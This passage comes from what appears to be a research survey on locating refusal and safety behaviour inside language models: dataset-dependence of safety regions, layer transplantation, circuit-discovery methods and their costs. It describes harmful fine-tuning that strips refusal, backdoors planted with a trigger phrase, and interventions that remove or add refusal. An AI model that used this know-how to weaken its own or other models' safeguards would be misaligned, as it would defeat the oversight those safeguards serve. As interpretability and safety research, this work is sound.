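- *SNIP* and *Wanda*, which they treat as one method with two alternative scores, select the highest-scoring weights in each matrix.
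- *SafeNeuron* scores a neuron by how much the model's internal representation changes without it, and keeps the neurons that score highly for every harmful query in the dataset.
- *NLSR* trains a LoRA update that makes the model safer, simplifies the update's matrices and keeps their largest entries.
- *SafeLayer* is the method of Li, Yao and colleagues, which rescales a range of layers and counts refusals of harmless prompts.

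For the three methods that select weights or neurons, they used the dataset from the original paper and nine new ones of the same size. They drew the new datasets from PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of questions and answers labelled by type and severity of harm, and each new dataset covered several types. They then calculated the IoU of the ten resulting regions, which is the number of components shared by all ten divided by the number that appear in at least one.

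They also repeated the calculation after removing each method's *utility region*, the components that it selects when given ordinary harmless prompts.

| Method | Unit | IoU of ten regions | IoU without the utility region |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | single weight | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | single weight | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | neuron | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | LoRA weight | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |
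| SafeLayer | layer | no region identified | no region identified |

The ranges cover different models and, for SNIP and Wanda, regions of different sizes. The 0.01 for NLSR comes from Mistral-7B, and the values for its other two models were 0.39 and 0.45.

Li, Su and colleagues conclude that none of the methods reliably finds a region that does not depend on the dataset. They suggest that safety may depend on many parts of the model that vary with the input, or that other neurons may take over when a region is frozen. They stress that their results show inconsistency but do not refute the methods' success in particular settings.

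Wanda's higher overlap is weak evidence that it finds safety weights better. As in the audit by Eswar and colleagues, its rankings are stable partly because the sizes of the weights don't change with the dataset.

### What an IoU of ten regions means

An IoU of 0.29 sounds like poor agreement, but the number depends heavily on how many regions the calculation includes. Each extra region can only shrink the set that they all share and enlarge the set that at least one contains. Suppose every region has the same stable core, which makes up a share $c$ of it, and the rest is unique to one dataset. The IoU of $n$ regions is then

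$$\mathrm{IoU}_n = \frac{c}{c + n(1-c)}$$

If regions share a core of 80% of their weights and nothing else, two regions have an IoU of 0.67 and ten have an IoU of 0.29. Li, Su and colleagues report an IoU of 0.29 for the top 1% of SNIP weights in Llama-2-7B-Chat, so up to 80% of each region could be the same for all ten datasets. The share could also be as low as 31%, if most of the other weights appear in nine of the ten regions. The IoU of each pair of regions would help to narrow this range.

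The IoU can also fall even when no dataset has unique components. If each search independently has a 90% chance of detecting each weight in the true region and never selects anything else, the IoU is about 0.82 for two datasets and 0.35 for ten. With more datasets it would approach zero, although each search still finds about 90% of the region.

A fair reading also needs a random baseline. If each of $n$ regions is a random selection of a share $q$ of a large number of components, the expected IoU is approximately

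$$\frac{q^n}{1-(1-q)^n}$$

| Share of components selected | Two random regions | Ten random regions |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.005 | almost 0 |
| 20% | 0.11 | 0.0000001 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.001 |
| 75% | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| 90% | 0.82 | 0.35 |

Even the 0.01 for NLSR, which keeps the top 20% of entries, is far above chance. The methods therefore find something that different safety datasets have in common, although the study rules out complete agreement.

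*Rewired or Gated?* (2026), which studies how models handle conflicts between a prompt and what they learned in training, includes such a baseline. It compares the overlap between the ten most important attention heads in base and instruction-tuned models with the overlap between two random sets of ten. The lowest overlap it discusses is 0.54, or seven shared heads out of ten, which is still statistically significant.

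Removing the utility region lowers the IoU if the stable core also handles ordinary prompts. For the top 1% of SNIP weights in Llama-2-7B-Chat, the IoU fell from 0.29 to between 0.17 and 0.20, depending on the size of the utility region. In the example with an 80% core, removing only half of the core would reduce the IoU to 0.17, even though all ten regions would still share two thirds of their remaining weights. The drop suggests that many of the shared weights are not specific to safety, but it does not show that the remaining safety weights mostly differ between datasets.

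### Similar prompts give similar regions

Li, Su and colleagues also added the datasets one at a time to see whether the overlap would level off. With SafeNeuron on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it seemed to level off when they started with the original dataset, as the last of the nine new datasets lowered the IoU, calculated without the utility region, by only 3.3%. But when they added the original dataset last, it lowered the same IoU by 23.7%.

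The nine new datasets come from one source and cover almost the same topics, while the original comes from a different source. Repeated samples from one source make a region look more stable than it is. Any greedy search that splits a single benchmark into halves has the same problem, because comparing the halves can reveal random error but not whether the blocks would also matter for other kinds of prompt.

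To vary the topic more, Li, Su and colleagues built datasets that each contained only one type of harm. They used five types for SNIP and Wanda, including cybercrime, drugs and violence, and 12 for SafeNeuron. For pairs of datasets, they compared the similarity in meaning between the prompts with the overlap between the resulting regions. Similarity and overlap had a correlation of 0.51 to 0.77 for SNIP and Wanda, and 0.12 to 0.28 for SafeNeuron.

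Five datasets give only ten pairs, and each dataset appears in four of them, so the correlations for SNIP and Wanda are imprecise. If the relationship is real, it may be because the model uses partly different weights to refuse different kinds of request, or because the scores pick up weights that process the topic and have little to do with refusal. Removing the region found with cybercrime prompts and testing whether the model still refuses requests about violence would help distinguish these explanations.

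Overlap cannot replace such a test, because two datasets could give different regions that have the same effect on behaviour. In the audit by Eswar and colleagues, LRP and integrated gradients gave different regions with the same effect. Li, Su and colleagues leave the relationship between overlap and actual safety to future work.

### The attempt to reproduce safety layers

The whole-layer method has two stages, and only the first gave consistent results when repeated. This stage locates the gap in cosine similarity between harmful and harmless prompts. Li, Su and colleagues repeated it with nine new sets of harmful questions on all four original models, and the gap opened and levelled off at similar depths each time.

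This supports the claim that aligned models start to separate harmful from harmless prompts at a consistent depth, but the layers where the prompts diverge may not be the ones that cause refusal.

The second stage uses refusal counts to set the exact boundaries. The code for judging refusals was not available, so Li, Su and colleagues built two replacements. One searched for stock refusal phrases and the other asked GPT-4 to classify each answer. They compared both with a human reader on 100 answers per model, using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when two raters always agree. GPT-4 agreed closely with the reader, with kappa between 0.88 and 0.98, while the phrase search scored between 0.70 and 0.93.

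Neither replacement reproduced the published results. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, neither matched the original number of refusals, even before rescaling. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the counts differed in size from the originals. For Phi-3-mini, the count seemed to be lowest when the range extended to the model's last layer, whereas the original study ended the range at layer 15.

They then replaced the harmless prompts with two sets from OR-Bench. Across the datasets, refusal counts for Llama-2-7B-Chat peaked when the range ended at layers 16, 20, 24 and 29, and those for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at layers 13, 16 and 28. For Gemma, even the original prompts gave a smooth curve with no clear boundary. Li, Su and colleagues conclude that the effect of rescaling depends on the data, and that several peaks are hard to explain by a single continuous run of safety layers.

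This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to freeze an exact range of layers, but the replication tested only the upper boundary and took the lower one from the first stage of the original study. The published counts for Llama-2 support the lower boundary better than the upper one, but the lower boundary still needs an independent test.

### Whether different models use the same layers

Block 3 came first in both model pairs, but the rest of the order does not carry over from one model pair to the other. Excluding Block 3 and the Llama pair's extra Block 8 leaves 15 pairs of blocks to compare on each benchmark. The Qwen and Llama orders reverse 6 of these on TwinPrompt, 9 on SGXSTest and 11 on AdvBench, while random orders would reverse 7.5 on average. Block 6 comes second in two of the Qwen orders but last or second to last in all three Llama orders.

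Even if the match at Block 3 is real, it does not show whether the important quantity is the layer's number or its relative depth. Layers 8 to 11 occupy 29% to 43% of the way through a 28-layer model and 25% to 38% of the way through a 32-layer one. A common rule matches layers by relative depth:

$$l_s = \left\lfloor \frac{L_s}{L_t}\, l_t \right\rfloor$$

where $l_t$ is a layer in a model with $L_t$ layers, $l_s$ is the matching layer in a model with $L_s$ layers, and the brackets mean rounding down. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) uses a method based on this rule, Command-V, as a baseline. The rule matches layers 8 to 11 of the Qwen pair with layers 9 to 12 of the Llama pair, three of which are in Block 3. Both hypotheses therefore predict almost the same block.

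Searching a deeper model would show whether the selected layers stay at the same relative depth or keep the same layer numbers. In an 80-layer model, the same relative depth as in the Qwen pair would correspond to roughly layers 23 to 34, far from layers 8 to 11.

The patching experiments by Lee and colleagues give some indirect evidence. In both OLMo models, the transition occurred about halfway through the layers, although one model has eight more layers than the other. This favours relative depth over layer number. But the transitions in Qwen2.5-14B and Yi-1.5-9B were eight layers apart even though the two models have the same number of layers, so neither layer number nor relative depth explains that difference.

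Some studies of fine-tuning describe a common pattern by relative depth. Zhao, Gong and colleagues, in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, report that in models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, the layers between 20% and 80% of the depth are stable and the final layers are highly sensitive. That range contains Block 3 in both model pairs, but it is so wide that it also contains most other candidates.

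### Layer rankings that stay stable

Other studies find that the important layers barely depend on the dataset. *Understanding Layer Significance in LLM Alignment* (2024) trains an on-off mask, like the layer-level masks described earlier, over the weight changes that alignment makes in each layer. The important layers it finds overlap by nearly 90% across substantially different alignment datasets.

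The 90% overlap is more impressive the fewer layers the method counts as important. If it selected three quarters of them, 90% would be a modest improvement over chance, since two random selections of that size would share 75% of their members on average. If it selected a tenth, the overlap expected by chance would be only 10%. The stable layers also may not be specific to refusal, because the masks cover everything that alignment training changes.

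Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, ranked layers by a form of reverse transplantation. They fine-tuned five chat models on five ordinary datasets, including school maths problems and general instructions. In each fine-tuned model, they restored five consecutive layers to the weights they had before fine-tuning and measured how much worse the model predicted the test answers, repeating this for every position of the five-layer window. The rankings from different datasets had an average rank correlation of between 0.61 and 0.87, depending on the model. The effect of restoring each window differed visibly between models, even on the same data.

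Overlap between the windows makes the rankings look more similar than they would for separate layers. Neighbouring windows share four of their five layers, and a 32-layer model has room for only six non-overlapping windows. But overlap alone would also make different models look alike, so the differences between models suggest that the stability is at least partly real.

Liu and colleagues also found that they could predict these critical layers without fine-tuning, by looking for where the model's internal representations change most. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, this was between layers 8 and 14 on all five datasets. Li, Yao and colleagues placed the same model's safety layers in almost the same range, 6 to 14, although Liu and colleagues used no harmful prompts to find theirs. These layers may therefore matter for many kinds of processing, not only refusal.

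Freezing the critical layers still helped protect models. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmful answers linked to a secret trigger phrase and counted how often the trigger produced fully harmful answers. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the rate was 35.0% after ordinary fine-tuning, 17.7% when they froze the five layers with the smallest representation change, and 9.0% when they froze the five with the largest. Since the critical layers adapt most readily to any new data, freezing them may simply slow learning, whether or not they contain the model's safety behaviour.

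Stability can also depend on the task. *Intention-Adaptive LLM Fine-Tuning for Text Revision Generation* (2026) finds the same important layers across datasets when models revise text, but not when they predict the purpose of a revision. In Qwen2.5-14B, the stable range is layers 5 to 31, more than half of the model, so fairly high overlap between datasets would be likely even by chance.

### Whether larger units are really more stable

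The studies that report stable locations mostly use layers or groups of layers, while those that report unstable ones use weights and neurons. Chance overlap explains part of this contrast, because it is much higher when a search selects a large share of a small number of units. For example, any two different sets of six blocks out of seven have an IoU of 0.71.

In the greedy searches by Zong and colleagues, the first four blocks selected for the Qwen pair on each of three benchmarks have an average pairwise IoU of 0.42, the same as random sets of four out of seven would give. SNIP also reached 0.42 for the top 9% of weights in Llama-2-7B-Chat across ten datasets, but there the random baseline is close to zero. An IoU of 0.42 is therefore strong evidence of agreement for SNIP but no evidence of it for the greedy searches.

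One can correct for this by measuring how far the observed IoU rises above its random baseline, as a share of the maximum possible rise:

$$\frac{\mathrm{IoU} - \mathrm{IoU}_{\text{random}}}{1 - \mathrm{IoU}_{\text{random}}}$$

This gives 0 for the first four blocks in the Qwen pair. In the Llama pair, the average IoU is 0.73 and the baseline is 0.36, so the corrected value is 0.59.

Larger units can also be more stable for a good reason. If neighbouring layers do similar work, small changes in the data may change which of them ranks first without moving the important region. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) has an example from 36-layer models that became broadly harmful after fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice. The study scored each layer by how strongly its state pointed in a direction linked to the harmful behaviour, compared with the base model.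 Layer 23 scored highest for medicine and finance. For sports, layer 35 scored 0.0732 and layer 23 scored 0.0731, so comparing only the top layers would count a disagreement despite the nearly equal scores. In the medical model, layer 22 was also close to layer 23, at 0.0710 compared with 0.0761.

But a large block can also hide real disagreement between benchmarks. When Zong and colleagues copied only layers 8 and 10 of the Qwen pair, the hybrid refused seven TwinPrompt prompts, as many as when they copied all of Block 3. The same two layers produced three refusals on AdvBench and none on SGXSTest. These counts are small, and layers 8 and 10 stand out partly because they were the best of several combinations on TwinPrompt. If the difference is real, refusals on the benchmarks depend on different layers within the block, and a search over four-layer blocks would still report the same location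 for all of them.

Testing single layers on several datasets and then grouping the same scores into blocks of two, four and seven would help separate these effects. If the raw IoU rises with block size but the corrected IoU does not, the larger blocks look stable only because there are fewer of them. If the corrected IoU rises too, neighbouring layers probably contribute jointly to the safety behaviour, and a block is a better unit than a single layer.

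## Greedy search and gradient methods on the same task

No published study appears to have run greedy block search and a gradient method on the same safety-trained models, so it is unknown whether they would pick the same layers. Zong and colleagues used no gradient method, and they list activation patching, causal tracing and learned block selection as future work. The closest evidence comes from research on circuits, the small sets of components and connections that reproduce a behaviour, where faster alternatives to greedy search already exist.

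### ACDC and its faster rivals

Conmy and colleagues introduced ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery) in 2023. It treats the model as a graph, with attention heads and MLPs as nodes. An edge connects each component to every later component that reads its output from the residual stream. As Yu and colleagues summarise the algorithm, ACDC visits the edges one at a time and deletes edge $e$ from the current graph $G$ if

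$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p_G \,\|\, p_{G \setminus e}\bigr) < \tau$$

where $p_G$ is the model's distribution over outputs and $\tau$ is a threshold that the researcher sets. ACDC tests each edge by activation patching. This is the one-pass backward elimination described earlier, applied to connections instead of blocks.

Many small losses can add up under this rule. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.01 and the search deletes 200 edges that each reduce the score by 0.005. Every deletion passes the test, but if the losses are additive, the final circuit differs from the model by 1, a hundred times the threshold. In a block search that reports the refusal count of the whole hybrid at every step, the accumulated loss is visible.

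ACDC also needs at least one run of the model per edge. In a 28-layer model, a graph with one node for each attention sub-module and each MLP has 1,653 edges. If each of the 28 attention heads in every layer has its own node, the graph has about 320,000 edges.

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* replaces these tests with *edge attribution patching*, which estimates the effect of patching every edge from two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts. The researcher then keeps the edges with the highest scores. The study concludes that this works better than ACDC, even though its estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects. Both can be true because choosing edges requires only a roughly correct order near the top of the list, not accurate effect sizes.

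*Edge pruning* (Bhaskar et al., 2024) trains a switch on every edge, much like the learned masks described earlier. The result therefore depends on the penalty and the starting values, but not on any deletion order.

Attribution patching and edge pruning save so much time because a graph has thousands of edges. These savings don't transfer directly to a search over seven blocks, where a researcher can test every combination and a fast approximation helps much less.

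### What the MIB benchmark adds

Comparisons between circuit methods used to be hard to interpret because each paper chose its own tasks and measures. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduced a shared benchmark with four tasks and five models. Attribution methods and learned masks performed best in the part that tests circuit localisation.

The benchmark scores a method over a range of circuit sizes. At each size, it measures the circuit's *faithfulness*, the share of the full model's behaviour that the circuit reproduces, and the score is the area under the resulting curve. A second measure, CMD, is based on how closely the circuit matches the full model.

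The two measures disagree when a circuit shows more of the behaviour than the full model. In the Qwen pair, for example, six aligned MLP blocks produced 24 refusals on TwinPrompt and all seven produced 19, so the six-block hybrid has a faithfulness of 126% relative to the full transplant. The extra refusals would increase the area under the curve but worsen the score on a measure of closeness. A fair comparison of greedy search with gradient methods therefore requires deciding beforehand whether the aim is to match the aligned model or to get as many refusals as possible.

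Later work has improved on the original entries. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition that used MIB. Two strategies for finding circuits were particularly effective: combining the results of several methods, and filtering out components whose contribution to the behaviour was unstable.

The audit by Eswar and colleagues gives a reason for caution about the first strategy. When they removed unimportant rows from Llama-3.1-8B, combining the LRP and IG rankings gave a perplexity of 66, compared with 830 for LRP alone and 98 for IG alone. But when they shuffled the IG ranks before combining the two, perplexity was 119, so most of the improvement over LRP did not require information from IG.

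*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) took MIB's two best attribution methods and replaced their gradient calculation with RelP, which is based on relevance propagation. RelP worked well for scoring edges on Llama 3.1, averaged over three random seeds. The study reports only the best RelP variant and takes the older methods' scores from the MIB paper, so choosing among variants may have somewhat inflated RelP's advantage.

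MIB's results thus support using gradients and masks to find circuits of heads and MLPs. But MIB is a general benchmark, and a method that performs well on it could still do badly on refusal, which depends on the whole answer and not only on the next token.

### Learned masks and heuristic search on safety

Yu and colleagues make the most direct claim about safety. They say that heuristic searches for safety components, including Zhou and colleagues' greedy search over attention heads, are often unstable and too computationally demanding, and they present *SafeSeek*'s learned masks as the remedy. However, they report no experiments with these searches to support the comparison.

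The published running times do not differ greatly either. Yu and colleagues trained their masks on 100 examples for 100 epochs, which took about 30 minutes. They used a cluster of eight A100 GPUs but note that one is enough for a single experiment, so training used between 0.5 and 4 GPU-hours. Zhou and colleagues report about six GPU-hours for their method. These figures suggest that both approaches are practical for a 7B or 8B model, although they come from different models and set-ups. Instability is harder to assess, because Yu and colleagues don't report how much their masks vary between runs.

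Yu and colleagues' backdoor experiments would suit a direct comparison better than ordinary refusal does. A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase triggers. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA on 1,000 examples, a tenth of which taught it to refuse whenever a prompt began with a nonsense phrase. The fine-tuned model refused every prompt with the phrase. Removing 0.42% of its neurons cut the refusal rate on these prompts to 0% for the type of data used in training and 0.4% for other data, while accuracy on school maths problems fell only from 72.5% to 72.0%.

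They also tested the reverse, and a circuit with about 1.7% of the neurons still gave the refusal on every prompt that contained the phrase and on almost none without it. This is better evidence of sufficiency than they have for the safety circuit, because garbled text would have failed the test.

The original and backdoored models differ only by the LoRA update, so a researcher could run greedy block search, gradient scores and learned masks on the same pair. Restricting the update to four chosen layers would also provide a known correct answer, which ordinary safety training lacks because it changes weights throughout the model. However, recognising a phrase is much simpler than recognising harm, so a method that finds the backdoor might still fail on real refusal.

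### Gradients and patching in the same model

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) applies a gradient score that takes little compute and a causal test that takes much more to the 36-layer model Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. The paper examines where the model computes its preference between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later.

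They used gradients for a broad sweep over hundreds of components, with 1,000 pairs of prompts. They then used activation patching on a different kind of prompt, which stated a time horizon explicitly, and reported component effects from 71 pairs. Patching ranked the attention sub-module of layer 24 first, followed by the MLPs of layers 35 and 31 and the attention sub-module of layer 21. The gradient scores also peaked at layer 24, with a second, lower peak at layers 31 to 35.

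This agreement is informative because the prompts differed and because patching also measured components outside the gradient peaks, so it could have contradicted them. The broader claim that four methods converge on layers 17 to 35 is weaker because that range covers more than half of the model. The range also isn't specific to time, since Rios-Sialer and colleagues could decode an unrelated variable, the reliability of a chain of reasoning, with about 95% accuracy throughout layers 19 to 31.

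When they changed the task to classifying time horizons as short or long, patching also picked out a cluster of MLPs in layers 8 to 11. Block 3 in the refusal study has the same layer numbers, even though this task is unrelated to refusal. A match in layer numbers between two studies is therefore poor evidence that they found the same mechanism.

A classifier read the preference most accurately at layer 26, but steering worked best at layers 19 to 22, so neither that layer nor the gradient peak would have been the right place to intervene.

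### What each method costs

The table shows how much compute it takes to locate refusal in one 28-layer model with 30 harmful prompts. The figures assume prompts of 50 tokens and answers of 2,000 tokens, the maximum that Zong and colleagues allowed. To put everything on one scale, a backward pass counts as two forward passes, a common rule of thumb.

| Method | Work required | Answers to label | Cost in tokens processed |
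|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search, 7 blocks | 840 generated answers | 840 | 1,680,000 |
| Exhaustive search, 7 blocks | 3,810 generated answers | 3,810 | 7,620,000 |
| Greedy search, 28 layers | 12,180 generated answers | 12,180 | 24,360,000 |
| Gradient at one point | 30 forward and 30 backward passes | 0 | 4,500 |
| Attribution patching with matched prompts | 60 forward and 30 backward passes | 0 | 6,000 |
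| Integrated gradients, 16 steps | 480 forward and 480 backward passes | 0 | 72,000 |

On these assumptions, even the search that uses the least compute uses about 370 times as much as one gradient score. Labelling adds to the difference. At a minute per answer, a person would need 14 hours to label the answers for the greedy search over blocks and 203 hours for the search over single layers.

Most of this gap comes from generating answers, not from the search. If a researcher scored each hybrid by its refusal margin, the preference for a refusing first word, every test would need only one forward pass over the prompt. The greedy search over seven blocks would then process 42,000 tokens, fewer than integrated gradients. Exhaustive search would process 190,500, and greedy search over single layers 609,000. A study that compares a search using full answers with a gradient of the first-word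 margin would therefore change both the search method and the measure of refusal.

The margin remains a poor substitute for the refusal count in reasoning models. Gradient methods also need more memory than ordinary generation, because they store intermediate results for the backward pass. This wasn't a serious obstacle for Eswar and colleagues, whose scoring took less than 15 minutes per model on a single A100.

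### The depths reported for 8B Llama models

Several studies have looked for safety-relevant layers in 32-layer Llama models with about 8 billion parameters. In one of these studies, *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) scaled the weights of one layer at a time up and down by 10% or 20% and counted how many harmless prompts the model refused. They selected the layer where the count changed most relative to the size of the scaling.

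| Method and study | Checkpoint | Question answered | Depth reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy transplantation, Zong and colleagues | saferlhf_ultra_sft into Llama-3.1-8B | Which MLP block adds most refusal to the base model on its own? | Layers 8–11 |
| Rescaling a range, Li, Yao and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Which run of layers most increases over-refusal when amplified? | Layers 6–12 |
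| Rescaling one layer, Li, Li and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Which single layer, from layer 11 up, most affects over-refusal? | Layer 13 |
| Whole-state patching, Lee and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct into copies that had lost refusal | By which layer is the aligned state enough to restore refusal? | Layer 17 on average |
| LRP, Eswar and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Which rows hold back refusal of hateful requests? | 44% of top rows in the last third |
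| IG, Eswar and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Which rows hold back refusal of hateful requests? | 40% of top rows in the first third |
| Learned mask, Yu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Which heads and neurons does refusal depend on? | Depth not reported |

The clearest disagreement is between LRP and IG, because they share a checkpoint, a set of prompts and a question.

The two rescaling studies partly disagree. Both use Llama-3-8B-Instruct and count refusals of harmless prompts, but Li, Yao and colleagues ended their range at layer 12, while Li, Li and colleagues found layer 13 more influential than layers 11 and 12. Li, Li and colleagues tested no layers below 11 because they assumed that earlier layers have no awareness of safety, so their result is no evidence against layers 6 to 10. A layer may also have a strong effect alone but a weak or negative one when added to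 seven layers that are already amplified. Li, Su and colleagues, who could not reproduce the boundary at layer 12, also found one of their peaks at layer 13.

In a separate test, Li, Li and colleagues used the hidden states of each layer from 11 to 31 to select 1,000 ordinary training examples that they expected to weaken safety, then fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each selection. The examples selected using layer 13 weakened safety the most on all three benchmarks. This shows that layer 13 represents something relevant to safety, but not that its weights produce refusal.

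The results for layers 8 to 11 and for layer 17 measure different things, because a patch at layer 17 includes the effects of layers 8 to 11. The rows found with LRP and IG suppress refusal, so they need not be at the same depth as the weights found by transplanting. Zong and colleagues also started from a base model, while Lee and colleagues started from models that had learned to refuse and then lost the ability.

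A reported depth can also change with training. In one set of runs, Lee and colleagues found that patching Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at layer 15 restored refusal after harmful fine-tuning. They then froze layers 0 to 17 and repeated the fine-tuning. The model stopped refusing again, but this time only a patch at layer 27 or 28 restored refusal.

The same study tested whether freezing layers 6 to 12 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct would protect refusal during fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples. Afterwards, the model refused at most 1% of harmful requests, compared with none when the same number of layers was frozen elsewhere. Yet in experiments by Li, Yao and colleagues, amplifying layers 7 to 12 by a factor of 1.2 had reduced the number of harmful prompts the model tended to answer from 29 to 9. Rescaling layers in this range strongly affects refusal, but freezing them does not stop harmful training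 from removing refusal through other layers.

### A gradient score for the transplantation question

The gradient scores used so far don't estimate what a transplant measures, but a suitable score is easy to define. Let $W_\ell^{\text{base}}$ and $W_\ell^{\text{aligned}}$ be the weights of layer $\ell$ in the two models, and give each layer a dial $m_\ell$ that moves it from one to the other:

$$W_\ell(m_\ell) = W_\ell^{\text{base}} + m_\ell \left( W_\ell^{\text{aligned}} - W_\ell^{\text{base}} \right)$$

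With $M$ as the refusal margin, the slope with all dials at 0 is

$$\left.\frac{\partial M}{\partial m_\ell}\right|_{m=0} = \nabla_{W_\ell} M \cdot \left( W_\ell^{\text{aligned}} - W_\ell^{\text{base}} \right)$$

The slope for a layer's dial, taken with all dials at 0, is a first-order estimate of how much refusal the base model would gain if that layer had its aligned weights. One forward and one backward pass per prompt give this estimate for every layer. If all dials are at 1 instead, the slope estimates how much refusal the aligned model would lose if the layer returned to its base weights.

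Comparing the two slopes can reveal interactions that either slope alone would miss. In the earlier three-block example, blocks A and B together add 20 refusals, and C always adds five. If A and B are complements, a simple formula for the total is $20ab + 5c$, where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the dials. The slopes for A and B are each 0 at the base model and 20 at the aligned model. If A and B are substitutes, the formula is $20(a + b - ab) + 5c$, and their slopes are each 20 at the base model and 0 at the aligned model. C has a slope of 5 at both ends.

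The published Llama results can be used to test this. On TwinPrompt, block 6 produced no refusals by itself but added nine when the other seven blocks were in place. Its slope should therefore be close to zero at the base model and large at the aligned model. If the measured gradients did not differ in this way, they would be a poor basis for choosing which blocks to search.

Real models will not follow these formulas exactly. The weights of two models can differ too much for a straight line to describe the effect, and a saturated margin has almost no slope. Measuring the slope at a few settings between 0 and 1 would reduce the error but would require more passes.

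### Combining gradients, search and a causal test

Gradients can rule out most layers with little compute, while a search can measure the combinations of layers whose effects gradients estimate poorly. A researcher with a matched pair of 28-layer models, 100 harmful prompts and 100 similar harmless ones could combine the two methods as follows. This is a proposal, and no published study appears to have tested it on refusal.

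1. Set aside half of the prompts of each kind for the final test.
2. On the other half, calculate each layer's slope at the base model and at the aligned model. Repeat the calculation on random subsets of the prompts to see which scores are stable.
3. Shortlist seven layers, taking those with a high slope at either end. Requiring a high slope at both ends would exclude complements and substitutes.
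4. Copy the 21 layers that are not on the shortlist into the base model. If this hybrid refuses often, the shortlist has missed something and needs more layers.
5. Search the shortlist with real transplants and full answers, and fix the choice of layers.
6. Test the chosen layers on the prompts set aside, along with control sets of layers that the search did not choose.

With 50 harmful prompts, greedy search over the shortlist tests 28 hybrids and needs 1,400 answers, while exhaustive search over the shortlist tests 127 hybrids and needs 6,350. Greedy search over all 28 layers would need 20,300 answers, more than three times as many as exhaustive search over the shortlist.

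The final test should include the unchanged base and aligned models, the base model with the chosen layers copied in, and the aligned model with those layers returned to their base weights. The third model tests whether the layers are sufficient, and the fourth tests whether they are necessary. Five control sets of layers, of the same size and from similar depths, bring the total to nine models. Each model answers 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, for a total of 900 answers.

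*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) shows why the final test matters. The study looked for the layer responsible for refusal in a 28-layer model by comparing average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. At layer 7, the two groups were about 2.5 standard deviations apart along the refusal direction, further than at the layer the study finally chose, so a shortlist based only on separation would have favoured layer 7. But no intervention strength at that layer both removed refusal of harmful prompts and produced refusal of harmless ones. At the chosen layer, removing the direction eliminated refusal completely, and adding it made the model refuse 93.8% of harmless prompts.

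The stability check in step 2 can remove layers whose scores depend on a few prompts, but a stable ranking can still be wrong, as it was in the audit by Eswar and colleagues. Only the transplants can show whether a layer carries refusal.
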